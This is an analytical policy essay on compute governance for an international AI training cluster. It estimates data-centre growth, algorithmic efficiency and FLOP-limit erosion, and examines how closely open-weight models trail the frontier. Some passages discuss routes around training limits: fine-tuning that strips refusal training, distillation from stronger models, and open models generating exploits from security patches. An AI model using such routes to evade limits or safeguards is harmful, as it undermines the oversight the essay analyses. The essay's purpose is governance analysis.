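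### How far companies would outgrow it

Since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months, Epoch AI reported in June 2026. If a cluster's size is fixed when it matches the record, its share of the record on opening day is:

share = 2^(−*t*/*d*)

Here *t* is the number of months until the cluster opens and *d* is the number of months in which the record doubles. If the cluster takes 24 months to build and the record doubles every 7 months, 2^(−24/7) is about one-eleventh, so a training run that took the record site two months would take this cluster nearly two years.

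The seven-month figure is based on only ten observations. When Epoch AI added random errors of a realistic size to the data, growth ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. Over 24 months, growth at those rates would leave the cluster with between a fifth and a twenty-sixth of the record.

Planned sites suggest slower growth. Epoch AI's June list has the record rising from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, a doubling every 10.3 months. At that rate, the 24-month cluster would have about a fifth of the record. Later revisions have made little difference. *AI data centers updates* shows that Epoch AI cut its projection for a future record-holder in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million, but raised Hyperion's to 4.1 million.

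| Schedule | Opens | Months after January 2027 | Share of record if it doubles every 7 months | Share if it doubles every 10.3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover or lease | October 2027 | 9 | 41% | 55% |
| Fast coalition build | July 2029 | 30 | 5% | 13% |
| New treaty facility | January 2033 | 72 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The first row is probably too pessimistic. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and Colossus 2 should reach 1.8 million H100-equivalents in February 2027. A coalition that took it over could briefly have one of the two largest sites in the world. If Hyperion opened on time in January 2028, the coalition's share would fall to about 44%.

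The last row shouldn't be taken literally, because the trend can't continue that long. The record for IT power has been doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, a single site would need about 180 gigawatts by January 2033, more than a third of what the United States now generates. Growth will slow well before then, though nobody knows when. Even if the treaty's planners waited to fix the cluster's size until construction began in 2030, it would open with only about 3% of the record on the faster trend, or 9% on the slower one.

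Planners could order a bigger machine to allow for growth. If the record grows from Colossus 2's current 1.5 million H100-equivalents on the seven-month doubling trend, a coalition would need about 16 million to match it after 24 months. That is four-fifths of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. At Hyperion's projected cost of roughly $15,000 per H100-equivalent, the total would be about $240 billion. On the slower trend, the coalition would need 7.4 million, for about $110 billion. Prices should fall by 2029, but the builders would also need several times as much electricity, and getting it would again be the longest wait in the schedule.

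These comparisons overstate the problem in one respect, since companies seldom use a whole site for one training run. A cluster devoted to a few large runs could do better than its share suggests. But companies may link several campuses for one run, which would leave the cluster further behind.

### Freezing construction outside the cluster

A ban on large training runs would not by itself stop companies from building data centres larger than the cluster and using them for inference. If the ban held, the cluster might still be the best place to train a model, despite being much smaller than those sites. If the ban collapsed, companies could switch the sites to training and overtake the cluster within weeks. Members would know this from the start, which would weaken their confidence in the arrangement.

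The date of an enforced freeze on outside construction matters more than how fast the cluster is built, because the record would stop rising once the freeze began. Suppose the coalition build goes ahead and the freeze begins when the members sign, at the end of June 2027. On the seven-month trend, the record would by then be 1.8 times its January level, and the cluster would open two years later with 55% of the record. If governments waited until the cluster opened to impose the freeze, its share would be fixed at 5%.

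This assumes that work stops everywhere, including at half-finished sites, which would be very expensive for their owners. A milder freeze would only forbid new projects. Epoch AI's list of Stargate sites includes one in New Mexico that should reach about 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028. Under the milder freeze, a shared cluster of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be about a third the size of the largest outside cluster in July 2029. But the coalition would know what size it had to beat, and could match it for about $70 billion at Hyperion's price.

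The freeze would have to cover chips as well as buildings. Computing capacity at the largest sites has grown about 3.3 times a year while their power supply has grown 2.3 times, so each megawatt supports about 1.4 times as much computing as it did the year before. If owners could keep installing new chips in existing buildings, they would double their capacity in two years without any construction. Inspectors would find new chips harder to detect than new buildings, so the freeze would depend on the chip registers and site inspections that a training ban needs anyway.

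A freeze would also speed up the cluster's construction by freeing turbines, transformers and chips that companies had reserved. But it would hurt everybody who uses AI. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and much of that goes to serving customers. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that electricity use at AI-focused data centres will triple by 2030. Governments could allow some supervised sites that only run existing models, but each would add to the computing power that someone could seize or divert if the agreement failed.

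### Replacing the hardware

Epoch AI estimates that a site with one gigawatt of IT power costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, counting the purchase price spread over the equipment's life. Electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion of this. CERN's entire budget, by comparison, is less than $2 billion a year. Chips go out of date long before buildings do, and replacing the computing equipment every three years would raise the site's annual cost to about $13 billion, while keeping it for seven would lower the cost to $7 billion.

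Members would have to keep paying after the cluster opened. Replacing all the hardware might cost $30 billion per gigawatt, so doing so every three years would average about $10 billion per gigawatt a year, not counting other costs. A member that fell behind on its payments could delay the next chip upgrade for everyone.

Without a freeze, this spending wouldn't keep the cluster near the frontier. At recent rates, new chips in the same building would almost triple its capacity after three years, while the largest outside site would grow about 36-fold. Under a freeze that covered chips, the same purchase would put the cluster ahead, taking it from 55% of the outside record in July 2029 to about 1.6 times that record after its first chip replacement in 2032.

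## How falling costs erode a training limit

The models that people can build within a fixed training limit keep getting better, because researchers find ways to get more capability from each FLOP. If only the cluster may train a model today, others could train an equally capable one below the limit in a few years. Chips also get cheaper, so more people can afford a training run of any given size. Freezing construction outside the cluster would do nothing to stop methods from improving.

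### Cheaper chips

Price-performance is the easier trend to measure. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by their total cost. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, it grew by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years.

The growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years of data with one big change of generation are weak evidence for a trend, but the rate is about the same over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 chip offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which is also about 49% a year. These are peak figures from specification sheets, so the gain on a real training run could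 be larger or smaller.

Cheaper chips let more people afford to break a training limit written in FLOP, though they don't weaken the limit directly, because a model still needs the same number of FLOP. If prices kept falling at the recent rate, the cost of the 16 H100-equivalents that MIRI's draft lets anyone keep unsupervised would fall from $500,000 in 2025 to about $68,000 in 2030 and $9,300 in 2035. Inspectors would then have many more small clusters to register.

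### Better training methods

Algorithmic efficiency seems to be improving much faster, but estimates of the rate vary widely. Researchers usually pick a level of capability, such as a benchmark score, and track how much training compute a model needs to reach it.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), which studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months. People usually round the result to a threefold gain each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text.

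Newer estimates, most of them higher, also include some of the gains from post-training, which can teach a model to reason through a problem before answering. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets 6, 10 or 20 times a year, depending on the method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. That estimate counts gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a more cautious range of 2 to 6.

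The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher, a co-author of MIRI's draft agreement. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) fitted a line for each level of capability through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. Depending on how Scher combined the lines, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year. Individual lines ranged from 2 to about 30,000, which suggests that the method is very sensitive to a few unusual models. Some newer models also do well because developers trained them for the benchmarks or had them generate longer reasoning, which moves some of the compute from training to inference. Allowing for other evidence, Scher's own guess is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

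Scher measured "catch-up", or how quickly people can reproduce an existing capability with less compute, which is the right measure for judging a training limit. Catch-up can be fast because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger language model's capabilities for 3% of the training compute. But distillation requires an existing larger model, so it helps people catch up with the cluster only if they can use the cluster's models.

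### How soon a capability falls below the limit

Suppose a capability needs *C*₀ FLOP today and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year. After *t* years, it needs:

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ ÷ *a*ᵗ

The cost in dollars falls faster because chips improve too. If a run costs *K*₀ today and price-performance improves by a factor of *p* each year, the cost after *t* years is:

*K*(*t*) = *K*₀ ÷ (*a* × *p*)ᵗ

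The time until the capability falls to a training limit of *L* FLOP is:

*t* = ln(*C*₀ ÷ *L*) ÷ ln(*a*)

Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and the limit is 10²⁴, as in MAGIC and MIRI's draft. If better methods divide the compute needed by three each year, anyone could legally train an equally capable model after about 4.2 years. If the run costs $100 million now, those methods would cut that to $1 million by then, and a 49% yearly gain in price-performance would cut it further, to about $190,000.

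The table shows the same calculation at other rates. The lowest comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP | From Grok 4's compute to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues | 6.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 3 times | Anson Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
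| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 2 years | 2.7 years |
| 20 times | Scher's overall guess | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | Scher's highest main result | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

Real models offer a rough check. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. That is less than a sixth of GPT-4's total 21 months later, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The true rate was probably higher, since DeepSeek-V3 beats the original GPT-4 on most benchmarks.

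At that rate, training a model as good as GPT-4 would have taken less than 10²⁴ FLOP by early 2026. If governments had adopted MAGIC's limit in 2023 and never lowered it, developers could have trained such a model within the limit less than three years later.

Scher's comparison of another pair, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B from the Chinese company Alibaba, suggests much faster progress. The newer model came out about seven and a half months later, took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on benchmarks, which implies that training efficiency improved about 40-fold a year. Qwen3-30B-A3B used about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so it would have been within MIRI's limit for new models.

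A similar check for 2026 is difficult because developers often don't disclose their training compute, but forecasts from late 2025 give some idea of what people expected. Scher predicted that someone would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp within a year of its release using a twentieth of the compute. A commenter who had called Scher's method unreliable predicted about a thirteenth, which would still be much faster catch-up than the usual threefold rate. However, the commenter thought such benchmark comparisons overstate real progress.

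For planning, I would assume that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold a year in the slow case, and I would treat a tenfold fall as quite possible. Satellites can't find a site with 100 H100s. In the slow case, such a site could spend eight months in 2031 training a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

The largest developers benefit from the same improvements, so falling costs don't necessarily let everyone else catch up with them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine the two trends in one formula:

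performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(investment))

The function *f*ₕ converts dollars into FLOP, and *f*ₐ converts FLOP into performance. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less (the access effect), and a given investment buys better performance (the performance effect). Both ideas are adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data.

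Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Many more people could then afford to train one that accurate, but a developer who still had $1,000 could train a better one. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that others will acquire them later. The leaders' advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a natural ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra spending on them achieves little.

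Both effects appear in data on 809 language models from 2022 to 2025. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. The compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low benchmark score fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

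Mertens and colleagues also find that some companies use compute far more efficiently than others, partly because they keep their methods secret. With an exclusive cluster, the training limit erodes as fast as outsiders improve their efficiency. Outsiders might improve more slowly than the industry does now if the cluster employed the best researchers and published little, though leaks of its methods would speed them up.

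A cluster that kept training larger models than anyone else would also keep its lead. With 1,000 times as much compute per run as outsiders, it would be about six years ahead at a threefold yearly gain, or three years ahead at a tenfold gain. This would help Intelsat for AGI much more than MAGIC, whose plan doesn't include building a lead.

But a lead doesn't make the outsiders' models any safer. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if the cluster has a better one. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the leaders' models for defence, for instance to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. But they warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may have a large advantage that better models can't remove. This defence would also require the cluster to use its best models, which conflicts with keeping them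 sealed off until someone proves they are safe.

### Whether a freeze would slow better methods

Supporters of a training limit have some reason to hope it would also slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues tested small versions of the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most of today's language models. They removed later improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than half, and together they saved less than the product of their separate effects would suggest.

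The Transformer mattered much more, and its advantage grew with the size of the run. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design, at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute that developers used in 2023 and estimate an advantage of about 350 times for an early version of the Transformer. They attribute 88% of the progress they could account for between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and to a better balance between parameters and training data. At small scales, total progress may have been only about 20-fold over the same period, less than the improvement in hardware.

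If this is right, some of the progress that looks like a steady flow of new ideas came from using a few old ideas in ever-larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the paper's figures to estimate what would have happened if training runs had never grown beyond 10¹⁸ FLOP. The compute needed for a given performance would have halved about every 13 months instead of every seven. At that slower rate, the compute needed for a capability would take about seven years to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Forethought concludes that a firm limit on training would last longer than people thought and that the case for restricting research is weaker.

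I think the evidence supports a slowdown but doesn't show how large it would be. Gundlach and colleagues used models with at most 29 million parameters, and their estimate for 2023 extrapolates the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude. They didn't run experiments on training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain most of the recent gains. Epoch also points out that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Some techniques may work best in small runs. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering training data helps at low compute and hurts at high compute, so outsiders limited to small runs could still benefit from it.

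Gundlach and colleagues have direct evidence that some improvements save more compute when used in larger runs. They only infer that limits on compute would make such improvements harder to discover, because researchers might not notice them in small tests. That seems plausible, but a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would still allow experiments a million times larger than 10¹⁸ FLOP. Researchers could learn a great deal from those, and the cluster could run larger ones.

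AI systems that do research could cancel out much of the slowdown. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month, though this doesn't measure how much the agents help. The agents run on inference, which most cluster plans would still allow outside the cluster. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress this way without any large training run. If such models raised the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 30, the 4.2 years in the earlier example would shrink to about 16 months.

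Whether that happens depends partly on how much research effort improves efficiency. If doubling the total effort more than doubles efficiency, AI researchers could speed up their own improvement without more chips. Published estimates disagree on whether it does. A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* adds that progress may be limited by how well millions of virtual researchers can divide up their work and combine the results. The need for large experiments would also hold them back. A freeze therefore offers some protection against automated research, but a government that allowed unlimited inference would rely heavily on an uncertain bottleneck.

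### Lowering the limit

Governments could lower the limit as methods improve. To keep restraining the same capability, they would have to divide the limit by *a* every year. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 3.7 × 10²² after three years if methods improved threefold a year, and to 10²¹ if they improved tenfold.

The number of chips that people may keep unsupervised would have to fall too. Under MIRI's draft, it would drop from 16 H100-equivalents to one in two and a half years at a threefold annual gain, or in 14 months at a tenfold annual gain. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be possible and say it would be wrong even if it were.

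Governments could instead start with a lower limit, but each tenfold cut makes the limit last only about two years longer at a threefold yearly gain, or one year longer at a tenfold gain. Each cut also bans more useful work from the first day.

MIRI's draft allows its limits to change after it takes effect, but governments would have to agree on each cut. A treaty could avoid repeated negotiations by setting a schedule of cuts in advance. But credible estimates of *a* range from 2 to 50, so any schedule would probably be too strict or too lax. It might be better to test the most capable legally trained models and cut the limit well before such models became dangerous. The margin would have to be generous, because a later cut can't remove a model that already exists.

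### Restricting research

Governments could also try to stop the improvements. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but think the agreement they propose needs them, partly because progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. A different approach to AI that needed far fewer chips could make the limit useless, perhaps with little warning.

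The draft would require training runs above 10²² FLOP to use only methods on an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in one of these runs, they would have evidence of forbidden research. The draft counts ways of selecting and generating training data as methods, which closes an important gap if data explain most of the recent gains. This also makes the restriction very broad, since a company could break the rules just by cleaning its training data in a new way.

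Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, expects that governments will need some restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. The interviews with researchers that the draft proposes would miss anyone who moved to a country that refused inspections, and governments might not let rivals see their classified programmes. Interviews would also be much less effective once AI systems were doing the research.

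A restriction can be useful without stopping every researcher. Governments could probably prevent companies from spending billions on better training methods, even if some academics and hobbyists carried on. If that reduced the yearly gain from 10 times to 3 times, a capability that would have come within the limit in two years would take more than four. Exempting the cluster's own researchers would make such a policy harder to defend, as it does for the training limit.

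### Slowing chip progress

Slowing chip progress would be easier to enforce because so few factories make advanced chips, but it would address the smaller cause of falling costs. Suppose governments stopped all improvement in chip price-performance while algorithmic efficiency kept rising threefold a year. The cost of a given capability would then take 4.2 years to fall 100-fold instead of 3.1. If algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold a year, the delay would be less than four months. In either case, the FLOP needed would fall as fast as it would have without the freeze.

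Even a ban on new chip designs might not hold prices steady. By Epoch AI's measure, Google's TPU v6e already offers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of the average chip sold at the end of 2025. Part of the difference arises because Epoch uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners as the TPU's price, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. If competition reduced that margin, buyers could get much more computing power for their money without any technical progress.

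Slower chip progress would still help keep small clusters expensive. Barnett suggests a cheaper way to do this, by limiting direct sales to small buyers and letting them rent computing from large data centres instead. The price of a chip matters less if most people can't buy one, and customers could still benefit from cheaper computing.

### Buying a fixed number of years

Governments could accept that the limit will eventually fail and use the cluster to buy time. If a dangerous capability would take *D* FLOP with today's methods, and the compute needed falls by a factor of *a* each year, a limit of *L* would prevent anyone from reaching it outside the cluster for ln(*D* ÷ *L*) ÷ ln(*a*) years. Nobody knows *D*, and *a* is very uncertain, so the treaty's negotiators couldn't honestly promise that the limit would hold until a particular date. Barnett warns that governments may recognise a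 point of no return only after passing it, and considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

The formula does help rule out some plans. *A Narrow Path* calls for a 20-year delay. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for that long, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in less than a second. The trend would surely slow before then. But even if the compute needed halved only every 13 months, a single H100 could train the model in about an hour and a half. A training limit could last 20 years only if algorithmic progress nearly stopped, because of research restrictions or a lack of new ideas.

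A delay of a few years is more realistic, but governments could easily waste it on negotiations and construction. Suppose they decided in January 2027 to build a new treaty facility and it opened six years later. If training efficiency tripled each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would then take about 1.4 × 10²³, and outsiders could train it within a limit of 10²⁴. Starting the ban before the facility opened wouldn't prevent this decline unless it also slowed research, but it would keep outsiders from training more capable models in the meantime. The cluster's safety researchers would also need to start work during those years, in existing data centres.

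## Capable models that are already public

A training limit stops people from making certain new models, but it doesn't remove the models they already have. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once developers release a model's weights, they permanently lose the ability to monitor its use, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. A government could order websites to delete the files, but people could still copy them from one another.

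Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. If governments adopted MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody could legally train that model again, but anyone could keep using it. Miotti's draft treaty would also ban possession, and enforcing that ban would require searching for files that fit on one hard drive.

### How far public models trail the frontier

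From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains that a statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. It then finds the capability scores that best predict all the results, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

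For each day, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous to open models, and when Epoch instead required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

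The lag shrinks when someone releases a strong open-weight model and grows until the next one arrives. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, came out on 1 December with a lag of 175 days.

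Public benchmarks probably overstate the capabilities of open models. Epoch says these models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models lagged by roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

Amazon (2026) found a similar pattern when it introduced Ergo. On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2, both ahead of Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 at 71.3. But Opus 5.5 led on private tasks from Amazon's businesses, scoring 85.3 to Ergo's 65.4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 58.6. Amazon designed the private test, so Ergo's lead over Kimi there is weak evidence, but the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate how far Ergo trailed Opus.

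For dangerous skills, open-weight models' lag behind closed models in cyberattacks matters more than their general average lag. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

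Models that run on one consumer chip are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that anyone with Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming chip that cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and just over twelve on a ranking based on users' votes.

To find the largest model that would fit, Epoch started with the chip's 29.8 gibibytes of memory and subtracted 6.6 for the text in use and 2 for other software. The remaining memory holds a model with roughly 40 billion parameters if each is compressed to about half a byte, from the two bytes developers usually use.

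Epoch AI lists no newer measurement for consumer chips. The lag may have shrunk, because small models were improving faster than the frontier in the users' ranking. But the strongest open models no longer fit on a single one of these chips. Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights alone would fill the memory of about 47 RTX 5090s at the same compression.

A small organisation could still run one of the leading models. According to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, Ergo needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Four of these have roughly the same combined peak rate as ten H100s, so an owner could stay within MIRI's 16-chip rule.

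### What owners could still do under a limit

An owner's simplest option is to run more copies. Ergo uses 55 billion of its parameters for each token, and a model performs about two operations per parameter to generate one, so each token takes about 1.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP. MIRI's ban on training begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, which would be enough for Ergo to generate about 9 trillion tokens. At 400 tokens a second, roughly Ergo's speed on Amazon's own service, one copy would take about 720 years to generate that many, but an owner with enough chips could run thousands of copies at once.

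A training limit doesn't cover any of this. Governments would need to restrict inference as well, as the IOCCR plan proposes, or limit how many chips each owner may have.

Owners could also spend more compute on each question. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Better use of an existing model can therefore create new dangers without further training.

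More compute doesn't overcome every weakness, though. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at a simulated attack on a company's network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the closed model Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

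Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, is easier to cover in law. It can add specialist knowledge or undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The practice is already common. More than 170,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face derive from Alibaba's Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

MIRI's cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training would let someone train Ergo on another 300 billion tokens, by the usual rule of thumb. That is enough for most ordinary fine-tuning, including fine-tuning that removes safeguards. Governments could specifically ban removing safeguards, but they would struggle to find people doing it on a few private chips.

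Finally, owners could use distillation to train smaller models on a large one's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives results for Qwen2.5 models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. The AIME and MATH benchmarks test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
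| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The first two rows are closer in active parameters than in total size, because R1 uses only some of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The 32-billion-parameter model fits on one RTX 5090. The smallest model kept much of R1's ability on MATH but lost most of it on AIME. Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad skills.

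About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this kind of training. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on them takes roughly 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in just over a day. That amount of compute is less than 1% of MIRI's cap on further training and well below the level at which developers would need approval for a new model.

A stricter rule could add the teacher's training compute to the student's. R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so every model trained on its outputs would exceed MIRI's limit. But inspectors would have to prove where the training data came from, which would be difficult if the developer had edited it or mixed in other text.

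### Whether open models would stall

Supporters of the cluster can reply that public models are only a few months behind because their developers have someone to follow. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which a leading company makes an advance, then others work out the main ideas, copy them and close the gap. An open model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, but only 4.8 months to pass Opus 4.5, which the article treats as the start of the next era. If the cluster kept its models and methods secret, this cycle would stop.

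The argument depends on how much open developers gain from the leaders. Epoch AI considers how a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. The company could invent better methods, but the leaders have more compute for experiments and probably more of the best researchers. It could copy the leaders' methods, but they can copy its methods too. Training on the leaders' outputs helps the trailing company most. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that this reduces the compute the company needs several-fold, but not tenfold.

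Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI says MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of them. Open developers would lose this source of training data if a secretive cluster replaced the leading companies.

Losing a fixed advantage would delay open developers but not necessarily stop them. Suppose that learning from stronger models lets them use a quarter of the compute they would otherwise need. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, open developers would make up for the loss in about 15 months. With a tenfold yearly gain, they would need about seven months. Catching up would take longer if their own methods also improved more slowly without the leaders' ideas.

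Some evidence suggests that these developers could make progress on their own. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could just copy. Strong reasoning also usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which a developer can do without a larger model to imitate. Interconnects predicts that open models will stay close to the frontier in coding, because public code is plentiful and computers can check many of the answers.

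Mint reports that Amazon also estimates Ergo is 19.6 times as compute-efficient as the original Kimi K2 base model on code it hadn't seen. Ergo came out less than 17 months after Kimi K2, so this is a rapid improvement between two open-weight models. But the estimate is Amazon's own and covers only code, and Amazon could have used ideas from closed developers. Open models have always improved while the frontier was advancing, so none of these examples directly tests the stalling argument.

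The training limit may matter more than the loss of teachers. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would ban new models on the scale of Kimi K2.5, whoever their developers learned from. If better methods made training three times as efficient each year, developers could train an equally capable model within the limit after about 19 months, or after about nine months if the yearly gain were tenfold. They would then only have matched the best open models of January 2026. Public models could still improve through fine-tuning and better use of inference, but a real slowdown seems likely for at least a year or two.

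Intelsat for AGI proposes a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 170 times the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. Open developers could continue much as they do now under that limit, so supporters of the plan would have to rely on secrecy, including keeping the cluster's own weights secure, to slow them down.

### How much depends on the starting date

A limit would also leave today's closed models in use unless governments withdrew them. If companies kept selling access, open developers could keep learning from those models. They might then catch up with the frontier as it stood when the limit began, if they were still allowed to train large enough models.

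The four-month lag understates how long that could take. It compares today's open models with past closed models, but the effect of a freeze depends on when open models will reach today's frontier. In a July 2026 analysis, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. scaling01 also estimated that Moonshot and Z.ai would need until late December to match Mythos Preview, a closed model, almost nine months after Anthropic announced it in April. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that under a high limit, public models could keep improving for most of a year after frontier training stopped.

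Public models also become more capable with every month the limit is delayed. If they continued to trail the frontier by an average of four months, a limit that started at the end of June 2027 would leave people with models as good as the frontier of about February 2027. If governments waited for a treaty to take effect in January 2030, public models would be close to the frontier of September 2029.

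Cyber capabilities are an example of the harm such a delay can do. AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps it had recorded, in April 2026, and warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would match them. By mid-October, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 at the level of the closed frontier from six to seven months earlier, just before or around the time of those jumps. A strict limit in early 2026 might have kept that level of skill out of public models for some time, but one that starts in 2027 may well be too late to do so.

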